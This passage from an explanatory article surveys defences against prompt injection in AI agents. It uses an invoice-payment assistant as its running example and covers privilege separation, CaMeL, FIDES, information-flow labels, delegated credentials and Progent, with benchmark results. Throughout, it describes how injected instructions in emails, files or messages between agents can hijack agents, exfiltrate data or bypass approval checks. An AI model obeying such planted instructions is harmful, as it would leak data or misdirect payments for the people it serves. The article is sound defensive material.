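OpenAI applies the method to a coding agent fixing a bug in a private repository. The repository contains instructions to install an unapproved dependency and disable a security test. Those instructions could affect the company's production software through the agent's edits. Dependency and repository rules block the unsafe changes, and the agent can propose a fix but cannot merge it. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the damage doesn't reach production.

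Powers also need testing in combination, because a command line with unrestricted network access can bypass limits on every other tool. Confirming that a control exists isn't enough. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) traced paths from skills, which are add-on packages for agents, to sensitive operations and verified 104 vulnerabilities. Eight of the agents had configurable approval layers, which covered 89 of these vulnerabilities, but 31 of the 89 remained exploitable. Some paths bypassed the policy check, and in other cases the policy didn't cover the operation. The main tests used permissive settings, so the total is weak evidence about carefully configured systems, but path tracing should find failures like these 31.

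### Splitting an agent by power

If a task needs all three properties, the system can have them without any single agent having all three. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports that specialists at the SANS Institute and Amazon's cloud business recommend this kind of separation.

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested a simple version in OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. One agent read emails and could only store a summary. A second agent could send email but saw only the summary. The researchers first ran 22,899 known attacks against a single agent and kept the 649 that succeeded. They then repeated these 649 under three defences:

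| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Single agent, structured summary | 92 (14.18%) |
| Two agents, free-form summary | 2 (0.31%) |
| Two agents, structured summary | 0 |

The split was clearly more effective than the summary format. But the comparison overstates how well all three defences work, because all 649 attacks had already succeeded once. Models vary between runs, so some of the attacks would probably have failed a second time even without a defence. Cheng and Tsao also didn't test adaptive attacks or measure how well the agents did their ordinary work. With both measures in place, 63.7% of the injections still left traces in the summaries. An attacker who knew about the split could try to write text that makes it into the summary and influences the second agent.

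A stricter design lets no free text cross the boundary. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the reading agent pass on only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. An amount such as 4,800 can be false, but it can't carry an instruction to the next agent. They also kept lists of values short so that an attacker could not encode a message in a long series of numbers.

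They tested the design on three agents, using one fixed injection against each. The attack success rate fell to zero for all three, from 31.7% for a shopping agent, 63.0% for a meeting scheduler and 98.9% for a bug-fixing agent. The shopping agent and the scheduler worked about as well as before. The bug fixer solved 45.0% of its tasks, down from 68.3%, because a bug report often contains details that don't fit into line numbers and categories. Typed fields therefore suit tasks whose important facts are easy to list in advance.

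Handling invoices is such a task. The table below shows the assistant split into a reader and a payer, and uses the letters from the Rule of Two.

| Power | Properties | Dangerous path from a supplier's email | After the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the mailbox | A, B | All the paths below start here; the mailbox also contains other suppliers' prices | The reader sees one email per session and can only submit typed fields |
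| Look up purchase orders | B | A reply reveals the company's orders to an outsider | Only the payer has access |
| Reply to suppliers | C | A reply carries out data or spreads a fraud in the company's name | The payer chooses one of four fixed replies, and software sends it to the vendor's registered address |
| Start payments | B, C | Money goes to an attacker, or a supplier receives too much | The payer uses a gateway that takes the account from the vendor register and checks the amount against the order and a daily limit |
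| Save notes | C | A false note misleads later tasks | Only a clerk can save notes |

The reader chooses a vendor from the register and submits it with an order number, an amount, a currency and a due date. Ordinary software checks each field's type and range. An invoice number may contain letters, so the software copies it into the payment record without showing it to the payer. No field holds a bank account, so an account number in an email cannot reach the payment. Even an injection that takes over the reader completely can only produce wrong values.

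The company gives up some flexibility, because a supplier who asks an unusual question gets a fixed reply or has to wait for a clerk. The payer also cannot flag suspicious phrases in emails, because it never reads them.

The payer still acts on untrusted values, so the split doesn't remove every attack. If an order is for £4,800 and the gateway allows a 5% difference for delivery costs, a supplier can falsely claim £5,040. The money goes to the registered account, which prevents easy theft by a stranger but not by a dishonest supplier. A supplier can also bill for goods that never arrived, or be paid twice for the same invoice if the gateway doesn't record which orders the company has paid. If clerks update the vendor register from emails, a fraudster can email them a new account number and bypass the split.

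*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) measured a similar remaining risk in a system that writes medical reports. A redesign with fewer privileges cut the success rate of attacks through poisoned reference documents from 31% to 10%, and of injections in data fields from 42% to 25%. It also raised report accuracy from 72.5% to 86.5%. The remaining attacks needed no extra privileges because they changed the content of a report that the system was supposed to write. The paper concludes that clinical findings need a check that doesn't depend on the model. For an invoice, the equivalent is a check against the company's warehouse delivery record, which the supplier cannot edit.

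## Can untrusted content be kept from steering the agent?

A supplier's email can still give the split invoice assistant a false amount but can't add a step to the payer's work. In programming terms, the email can affect data flow (the values the tools receive) but can't add to control flow (which tools run, and in what order).

The company had to design that split by hand for a single task, but more general designs aim for the same result across many tasks. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the principle behind these designs: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The researchers, from Google, IBM, ETH Zurich and other organisations, doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models, so all six of their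 patterns limit what an agent can do.

### Six design patterns

In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never sees the result. If a clerk asks which bills are late, for example, the model selects the report on overdue invoices. A supplier's email can't redirect the model because the model never reads it. The model could still select the wrong action, for example if the clerk's request includes text pasted from elsewhere, but every action on the list should be safe to run. However, someone has to write each action in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that an assistant that organises a user's files would lose most of the benefit of a language model under this pattern, because it couldn't search by meaning.

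The plan-then-execute pattern lets the model read tool results only after it has committed to a list of tool calls. If a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their manager, the agent plans to read the calendar and then send one email to the manager's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email. A fixed plan protects less when its tools are powerful. Even if a file assistant commits to using only a search command and a move command, an attacker could use an injection to make it move sensitive files to a public network drive. The pattern doesn't suit tasks where each step depends on the result of the last one.

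Map-reduce gives each document to a separate, isolated model that can return only a tightly constrained answer, and a second step combines the answers. For example, an agent may have to find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounts department. One model per file answers true or false, and the second step sends the files marked true. An attacker can get a malicious file sent, but can't use it to affect how the agent treats any other file. The pattern fails when a task can't be split by document, such as when the agent has to compare the wording of two contracts. The reader in the split invoice assistant follows this pattern.

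Willison proposed the more general dual LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and calls tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable. The privileged model can then include that variable in an email without seeing what the variable contains. An injection can't choose a tool, but it can still corrupt the answer. If the quarantined model drafts a reply from confidential emails, for example, the draft could carry some of their contents in invisible characters. The privileged model also can't change its plan based on what is in the untrusted text.

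The code-then-execute pattern extends this by having the privileged model write a whole program, with loops and conditions, before any untrusted data arrives. A program can handle a request such as "tell my regular collaborators that I'm away next week", where the number of emails isn't known in advance. An attacker can still manipulate the contents of those emails, as in the two previous patterns. The model also has to write code for data it hasn't seen.

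Context minimisation deals mainly with injections in the user's own request. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add instructions to offer a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database query, then deletes the request from the model's context before the model writes its answer from the query results. The added instructions could still distort the query, and the answer can't cover any detail of the request that the query left out. The invoice assistant needs this pattern less because it takes requests only from clerks.

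### CaMeL on the invoice assistant

Debenedetti and colleagues identified a weakness in the dual LLM pattern when they designed CaMeL at Google DeepMind in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with their example. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes, so anyone who can edit them can have the document sent to their own address without changing the privileged model's plan.

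CaMeL is a code-then-execute system that also tracks where every value came from. Suppose a clerk asks the invoice assistant to pay the latest invoice from Northgate Paper if it matches the company's order. The privileged model might write this program:

```
email = get_latest_email(vendor="Northgate Paper")
bill  = quarantined_model("Extract order number, amount, account", email)
order = get_purchase_order(bill.order_number)
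if bill.amount <= order.amount:
    pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

The system handles the request in four steps:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools. It has not seen the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software for a restricted version of Python, starts to run the program. It fetches the email and attaches tags that record the source and who may read it.
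3. The quarantined model extracts the three fields. It has no tools, so an injection can only make it return false values. The interpreter gives `bill` the same tags as the email.
4. Before the interpreter runs `pay`, it checks the company's policy, which says that the account must come from the vendor register. This account came from an email, so the interpreter refuses the payment or asks the clerk.

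The privileged model wrote a careless program, and the policy caught the mistake. A better program would look up Northgate's account in the register, and the payment would then pass that rule. The amount and the order number would still come from the email, so the policy needs further rules, such as requiring that the company placed the order with Northgate and that the payment doesn't exceed the order's total. The interpreter also tracks conditions. Because `pay` runs only if the comparison succeeds, the decision to pay depends on the email too.

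CaMeL calls its tags capabilities, but they differ from the tokens in Hardy's paper. A CaMeL tag describes a value, and a separate policy determines what the system may do with that value. The design can also improve privacy, because extracting fields is easier than planning. A small model on the company's own computers could do the extraction, so the provider of the privileged model would never see the emails.

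The designers do not consider prompt injection solved. In the passage Willison quotes, they say that users have to write and maintain security policies, and that frequent approval requests can tire people into agreeing to everything.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Several groups ran CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark in 2026. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a full run in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL solved only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The SecureClaw system, a competitor that lets the model keep choosing its next step, solved 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to their test setup, which may have lowered CaMeL's score.

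In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) separated the effect of CaMeL's fixed program from that of its policy checks. They ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, with the checks off and then on. The attack counts below cover only the runs that finished.

| CaMeL on the banking tasks | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks solved, checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary tasks solved, checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
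| Successful attacks, checks off | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
| Successful attacks, checks on | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |

With so few tasks, the solution rates are uncertain by 20 points or more in either direction, but the checks lower them substantially with both models. The fixed program stopped nearly all the attacks by itself. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call or file that the program for the user's task would not normally include.

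Two of the five successful attacks fell into this supposedly safe group. Both involved a request to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction and ran the matching tool, which gave control back to the file's author. A fixed program therefore protects the plan only if it doesn't follow instructions in untrusted text.

Stronger models seem to lose less usefulness under CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrating agent divides professional tasks among four specialist agents. With CaMeL on every agent but no policies, the success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points. The researchers first had to add the exact output format to every tool's description,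 because the privileged model must write the code that reads a tool's output before the tool runs.

CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. For the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Planning takes especially many tokens when the agent operates a graphical desktop, since the program needs a branch for each screen that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planning model produced about three times as many output tokens as all the quarantined calls combined. The run of 17 tasks cost $5.40, and an added check on the structure of web pages raised that to $11.57.

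Protecting each agent separately doesn't automatically protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each with its own CaMeL. A user asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained an injection, which the first two agents kept safely in variables. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted request, and its program sent the applicants' details to an outsider as well as to the colleague.

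The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits messages between agents into instructions, which the receiving agent's planner reads, and variables, which the planner can use without seeing their contents. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence. The trace of how the injection crossed between agents is therefore more informative than the averages.

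### Labels and the rule for a call

The tags in CaMeL are an example of information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity, keeps the labels attached as the data moves, and blocks forbidden flows. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft worked out how to apply it to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

A label ℓ = (*i*, *R*) has two parts. The integrity part *i* is T for trusted data or U for untrusted data. The confidentiality part *R* is the set of people who may read the data. The symbol ⊑ means "may flow to". Trusted data may go where untrusted data is acceptable, but not the reverse, so T ⊑ U. Data may also move to a smaller set of readers, but not a larger one:

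(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊑ (*i*₂, *R*₂) if *i*₁ ⊑ *i*₂ and *R*₁ ⊇ *R*₂

When a system combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that respects both:

(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (*i*₁ ⊔ *i*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

Here *i*₁ ⊔ *i*₂ is U if either part is U. An output *y* that derives from inputs *x*₁ to *xₙ* therefore has the label

ℓ(*y*) = ℓ(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*xₙ*)

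Everything in a language model's context counts as input, because there is no established way to tell which parts of a prompt influenced the response.

The system then checks each tool call. Let ℓ_f be the label of the context in which the model chose the tool *f*, and let ℓ₁ to ℓₙ be the labels of the call's arguments. The policy sets a limit π for each of them. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the rule in this form:

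permit the call if and only if ℓ_f ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument *i*

Suppose the invoice assistant reads an email from Northgate, labelled (U, {clerk, Northgate}), and an order the company placed with Alder Print, labelled (T, {clerk, Alder}). Anything it writes using both gets the label (U, {clerk}). The assistant can show that text to the clerk but can't send it to Northgate, which isn't a permitted reader. It also can't start a payment if the policy requires a trusted context.

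The split assistant can send suppliers only fixed replies. With reader labels, it could write freely to Northgate as long as it used only data that Northgate may read. An injection could still make such a reply false or rude, but the reply couldn't contain Alder's prices.

A rule that checks only the confidentiality part of the label limits where data can go, but an injection can still choose the agent's actions. Checking only the integrity part prevents this, but allows confidential data to be released if a trusted request led to the release. The company may want that, for example when a clerk deliberately sends a price list to an auditor.

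Labels on values also miss some leaks. If the assistant emails only suppliers whose contracts are about to end, a supplier can infer from getting an email that its contract is about to end. Costa and colleagues' system doesn't block such indirect flows, because doing so would mean forbidding almost every visible action once the agent has read anything confidential.

Garby and colleagues found two leaks of this kind in CaMeL. Its interpreter updated labels only in the branch of a program that ran, even though a branch not running can also reveal a secret. It also restarted failed programs through a loop it didn't track. Each failure could reveal one bit, so repeated failures could reveal a whole secret.

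An alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every operation carries labels forward. A proof checked in Lean shows that every program in the language has a property called noninterference. Roughly, changing the secret data doesn't change the probabilities of what an outsider observes, apart from whether the program finishes. The proof covers the interpreter that actually calls the model, but it can't show that someone labelled the company's data correctly.

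### FIDES

If an ordinary agent simply adds labels, its context becomes untrusted as soon as it reads one email, and a strict policy then blocks every later payment. FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, avoids some of these blocks by hiding data selectively. When a tool returns a result, FIDES hides a field in a variable only if showing it to the planning model would make the context's label more restrictive. For example, the model might see when an email arrived but not what it says.

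The planner can pass a variable to another tool, have a quarantined model extract something from it, or open it, which brings tighter restrictions. The planner keeps choosing its next step as data arrives, which makes FIDES more flexible than CaMeL, whose program is complete before then.

FIDES can also add a data type to each label. As with the typed fields in the split invoice assistant, a policy might then let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email influence a payment but still block free text from the same email. The tests of FIDES didn't include this feature because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it.

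In those tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent with GPT-4o. With its policy checks off, FIDES let 21 through, because the planner could open a hostile variable and carry on. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against FIDES or against an ordinary agent with labels. These counts leave out cases that the benchmark scored as successes but the researchers judged harmless or permitted by the policy. The two protected agents differed in how many ordinary tasks they completed:

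| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with labels and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse only on the travel tasks. The policy allowed many travel tools to run in an untrusted context, so hiding the data didn't help, and GPT-4o often handled variables badly. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of them.

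However, a better model can't recover all the losses. In 43.8% of the banking tasks, the right sequence of actions depends on the content of the data, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

### Label explosion and deliberate exceptions

A join never makes a label less restrictive. In a long session, the invoice assistant might read emails from ten suppliers and orders from ten others. Everything it writes afterwards is labelled untrusted and readable only by the clerk, whichever document it used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this as label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

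Some researchers try to measure how much each input affected an output, for instance by removing an email from the context and checking whether the agent still chooses the same action. Systems can also label smaller units, such as the text from each website. But tracking labels precisely through a language model is still an open problem, and practical systems rely on fresh contexts, hidden variables and deliberate exceptions.

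The policy can allow two kinds of exception. Declassification permits a specified release of confidential data, such as sending an auditor the total value of the company's orders. Endorsement lets the system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. For example, if the payments gateway checks an emailed amount against the purchase order, the policy could endorse that amount for that payment.

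Attackers will try to exploit any exceptions, so a policy has to authorise each one. A digital signature can inform that decision, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that a signature only shows where a document came from and doesn't establish that it is safe or correct. For example, a genuine supplier can sign a false invoice.

Kolluri and colleagues used endorsement to reduce the number of approvals. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by telling the planner about the labels and policies, so that it can look for a plan that doesn't break them. Before the planner opens a variable, it has to explain why and list the actions it intends to take. It can also ask the user to endorse the contents. If an email contains ten tasks that each need a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

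On AgentDojo with the model o4-mini, this reduced the total number of human interventions from 36.8 with FIDES to 19.2, while task completion fell from 75.7% to 73.2%. With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without intervention, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action. The last comparison suggests that studies overstate the drawbacks of flow control when they compare it with an agent that acts freely, because a cautious company wouldn't let an unprotected agent make payments without asking.

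The experiment assumed that people always decide correctly. A mistaken endorsement is worse than a mistaken approval, because it can let a hidden instruction control all ten actions instead of one. PRUDENTIA has no equivalent shortcut for declassification. The user has to approve each release of private data separately, because the researchers thought the decision depends too much on the situation.

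Garby and colleagues recovered lost tasks with Randori, an agent written in their own programming language. Its planning model can write endorsements into the program only before any outside data arrives. Error messages from a failed program could carry untrusted text into the next attempt, so Randori tests its attempts on artificial data and runs only the finished program on the real system.

With GPT-5.2, Randori solved 75% of the ordinary banking tasks, twice the rate CaMeL reached with checks on. Part of the difference may be because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. But endorsement clearly contributed too, since removing it lowered Randori's rate from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5.

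Attacks on Randori succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs, both on the same task. The user told the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The program did what the user asked, and the endorsement let the file's contents through. Blocking endorsement stops the attack but also prevents the legitimate payment. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL failed on the same kind of case in its original evaluation.

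The invoice assistant routinely does this kind of task. Labels can show that an invoice came from a supplier but not whether the company owes the money, so any endorsement should depend on the checks against the company's own records.

Two other designs from 2026 make the restrictions more local:

- *APPA* (2026) keeps a separate label for each branch of an agent's work, so a hostile web page in one branch doesn't restrict the others. It also accepts tools that nobody has labelled. A classifier can assign a label to their output later, up to a limit declared in advance, but the guarantee holds only if those labels are at least as strict as correct ones would be.
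- *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets an agent that reads untrusted text keep its tools, which the dual LLM pattern forbids. The flow rules restrict the calls it can make after reading.

The second design is flexible, but it still solves fewer tasks when its policies are enforced. Garby and colleagues report that its implementation solved 15 of 21 messaging tasks without policies but only 8 with them, compared with 7 for CaMeL. Many of the tasks it could no longer solve required flows that no secure policy would allow.

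### Adoption by late 2026

By late 2026, some widely used harnesses had begun to include information-flow control, but only as an experimental feature that developers had to turn on. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. A developer labels the data that each tool returns and specifies what each tool will accept. The framework passes the labels on and checks them before each tool call. By default, it also hides untrusted results from the main model and sends them to a quarantined one.

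In this release, if a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its output as trusted and public. If the invoice assistant's mailbox tool had no label, a hostile email would count as trusted text and pass the integrity checks. This default is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, and Microsoft asked users whether it should choose a stricter one.

A later article, Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, describes experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line. When a developer enables it, the agent keeps a label for its whole context and enforces policies on selected GitHub tools, but not yet on tools from other servers. GitHub's server can supply the labels. It marks content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. Treating all private repositories as trusted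 is convenient but imprecise, because they can contain text that someone copied from outside.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the Claude Code harness as combining a model's assessment of each action with permission rules and an optional sandbox. This combination doesn't track where data came from.

Wider adoption will take work on each tool. Microsoft published a gateway that adds labels to existing Model Context Protocol servers, but for every tool someone must describe its output format, write a function that passes labels from inputs to results, and write or choose a policy. This is manageable for the invoice assistant's few tools, but a general assistant with hundreds of tools would need far more labelling, and one wrong label could let untrusted text through.

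## Whose authority does the agent use, and how is it limited?

Information-flow labels control which data may influence a payment, but the payments service also needs to check whose permission the request relies on. The assistant could use the clerk's own login, an account that belongs to the assistant, or a grant that names the clerk, the assistant and the task. A legitimate payment goes through in all three cases, but the choice affects how much an attacker gains by misleading the model and how well the company can later work out what happened.

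### Three sources of authority

The clerk's login is the quickest to set up. An agent that works in the clerk's browser, for example, inherits every session open there. If the clerk can also edit the vendor register or read payroll records, an attacker who hijacks the assistant with a hostile email can do the same. The logs list every action under the clerk's name, so the company can't tell whether the clerk or the assistant made a fraudulent payment. OpenAI advises companies to give agents identities distinct from those of employees.

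A service account gives the assistant its own identity. The company can leave payroll and the vendor register out of its permissions, and the logs separate its actions from the clerk's. But this setup recreates the confused deputy problem almost exactly, because the account has to cover the work of every clerk who uses the assistant. A clerk who may see only stationery orders can ask about the legal department's orders, and the database will return them because it checks the assistant's permissions, not the clerk's. Help Net Security reports specialists' advice to filter records by the user's permissions before they reach the model's context. An agent shouldn't retrieve a record that its user can't open in the normal application.

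In practice, many agents often share one account. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory proposal by an Anthropic employee, explains that the person who creates an agent usually lacks the authority to issue credentials for the services it will use, so all of a customer's agents end up with the same credential. The logs then don't show which agent acted.

With a delegated grant, the clerk authorises the assistant to act for them on a particular task. A service that receives the grant can require permission from all three sources:

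effective authority = clerk's permissions ∩ assistant's permissions ∩ task's permissions

Suppose the clerk may edit the vendor register and make payments up to £10,000, and the assistant may make payments up to £5,000 for any department. The task is to pay Northgate Paper for a £4,800 order. The assistant can do only what both sets of permissions and the task allow, which is to pay Northgate up to £4,800. A hostile email can't make the assistant edit the register, and the clerk can't use the assistant to make payments for other departments.

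| | Clerk's login | Service account | Delegated grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a hostile email can reach | Everything the clerk can do | Everything the account can do, for any clerk | Only what the clerk, the assistant and the task all allow |
| What a clerk can reach through the assistant | Nothing new | Records the clerk couldn't open directly | Nothing new |
| What the logs show | The clerk | The assistant, or just a group of agents if they share an account | The clerk, the assistant and the task |

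The grant reduces the confused deputy risk but doesn't eliminate it, since an email can still mislead the model into misusing any permission inside the overlap. The grant also requires a signed-in clerk. If the assistant processes invoices overnight with nobody signed in, it has to use its own authority, which the company should keep narrow.

### The draft standard

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing standards can support both arrangements. The paper, dated July 2026, is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is not itself a standard, and by 9 September an IETF working group had adopted it and replaced it with a draft of its own, so the details may change. One of the paper's six authors works at OpenAI,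 so the paper and OpenAI's guide are not independent support for the same design.

The draft treats an agent as a workload, a running piece of software with its own identifier and credentials. The agent gets access through OAuth, a widely used framework that lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password. The clerk signs in to an authorisation server and approves the requested access. The assistant then proves its identity to the server and receives an access token. The token identifies the clerk and the assistant in separate fields, and Kasselman and colleagues require services to consider both when deciding on a request. For overnight work, the assistant can obtain a token on its own behalf.

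The draft says that translating a task, which it calls a mission, into a list of permissions is out of scope. It notes that people usually express the mission in ordinary language.

### From a task to a credential

OpenAI's guide adds a token for the task itself. For the invoice assistant, the process could work like this:

1. The clerk signs in and asks the assistant to process Northgate's latest invoice. The company's authorisation server creates a task token that identifies the clerk and the running copy of the assistant, and records the permitted purpose and scope.
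2. The model requests the purchase order. The harness exchanges the task token for a credential that lasts a few minutes and works only for reading from the orders database.
3. The harness attaches this credential to the call. The model receives the order but never the credential.
4. The database checks for itself who is acting, on whose behalf, for which action, and whether the credential is still valid.
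5. When the model requests a payment, the harness makes a separate exchange for a credential that only the payments service accepts. That service applies the company's payment rules before it moves any money.
6. When the task ends, the task token expires and the harness can't obtain further credentials with it.

Credentials are kept out of the model's context because an injection could make the model reveal them. Kasselman and colleagues prohibit giving the model any access to credentials. They also reject fixed API keys as agent identity. Anyone who copies such a key can use it, it usually stays valid for a long time, and it doesn't show who is using it.

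A credential can be limited further, to a single transaction with fixed details. The payments service may consist of several smaller services that pass a request along, and a credential could end up in a log file at each hand-over. The draft recommends that the service swap the access token for a transaction token, which is limited in this way. An attacker who finds the token for a £4,800 payment can't use it to request £48,000.

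A hijacked model can still misuse a credential it can't see, because the harness attaches the right credential when the model requests a call. Hiding credentials prevents theft, but limiting misuse depends on the credential's scope and the rules at the service.

Ending a task early requires both stopping the agent and revoking its credentials. OpenAI warns that stopping the agent may not invalidate a token it has already passed to another service, and that revoking a credential doesn't halt work already under way. Short token lifetimes limit the damage if the company fails to revoke a token. In Carleton's design, a retired agent can keep its access for the remaining life of its last signed identity statement plus the life of an access token. If the statement lasts five minutes and the token lasts an hour, the agent keeps access for at most 65 minutes. The July draft also lets services subscribe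 to security notices, so that they can drop a revoked token before it expires.

Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to include the agent, the user it acted for, the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time and an identifier that connects related requests. They also require any risk assessment that influenced the decision and any later revocation to be recorded. OpenAI adds the effect, so investigators can tell a blocked attempt from a completed payment.

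### A rule for every tool call

A credential for the payments service shows that the assistant may make payments, and a policy check then decides whether it may make a particular payment. Under default deny, a tool call fails unless a rule allows it, which applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. The specialists in Help Net Security's report consider default deny for every tool call the most critical pattern in agent security, and they name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as engines that can run such policy checks at scale.

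A readable rule for the invoice assistant could be:

```
allow start_payment(payee, amount, order)
    when payee is in the vendor register
     and order names payee as the supplier
     and amount > 0
     and amount <= unpaid balance of order
deny everything else
```

The model supplies only the payee, amount and order number, and the gateway looks up everything else in the company's records. A £4,800 payment to Northgate for a £4,800 order passes, but a second payment for the same order fails because the unpaid balance is now zero. The document-signing subscription from OpenAI's example also fails unless someone has placed an order for the renewal, so the rule restores a restriction that the conventional program imposed.

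The gateway has to check the balance and reduce it in one step. Otherwise two requests that arrive together could both pass before either payment counts against the order.

Default deny also helps when a tool changes. OpenAI notes that an update may give a connector that only reads data today the ability to write it. With default deny, if the payments service adds a refund function, the assistant can't use it until someone adds a rule that allows it.

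### Progent: rules that change during a task

The payment rule can stay fixed because the job stays the same. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for agents whose tasks vary. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool, depending on the call's arguments. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. When a call is blocked, the agent receives an explanation and can try another approach.

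A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside data. The policy may have to change later. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, so the first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account. The agent now needs permission to read messages and post to Slack. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to send the whole inbox to an outsider, which would require permission to send email.

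After a tool call, the policy model first decides whether an update might be needed, without seeing the result of the call. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold at once, compares the two. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. The system applies the new policy *P*′ automatically only if

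*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. The set of permitted calls therefore never grows without approval, even if the injection fools the policy model completely. But the solver can't distinguish Alice's legitimate request from the attacker's, because both add a permission, so a person or another component has to decide whether to approve each one.

The subset rule also does not protect against a policy that is already too broad. Suppose an approved policy allows payments to any account, and a forged email causes the policy model to allow payments only to the fraudster's account. The solver accepts this change as a narrowing because the old policy already allowed payments to that account.

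With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks there used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and hand-written rules stopped them all.

The main tests automatically approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user. So the 1.0% is evidence that the policy model usually wrote sensible rules, and it doesn't measure the protection from the solver. Shi and colleagues also compared other settings on AgentDojo:

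- With the first policy fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded.
- With narrowings applied and all expansions refused, the rate was slightly below the 1.0% for automatic approval.
- With a careful person reviewing the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions.

The attack success rate also depended on the policy model. It stayed below 5% with every model tested, but only the best model brought it down to 1%. Three kinds of adaptive attack, including an automated one, raised the rate only marginally. Progent doesn't address attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as a web page written to make a shopping agent prefer one product. The AgentDojo results exclude two attacks of this kind.

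### Mandatory access control

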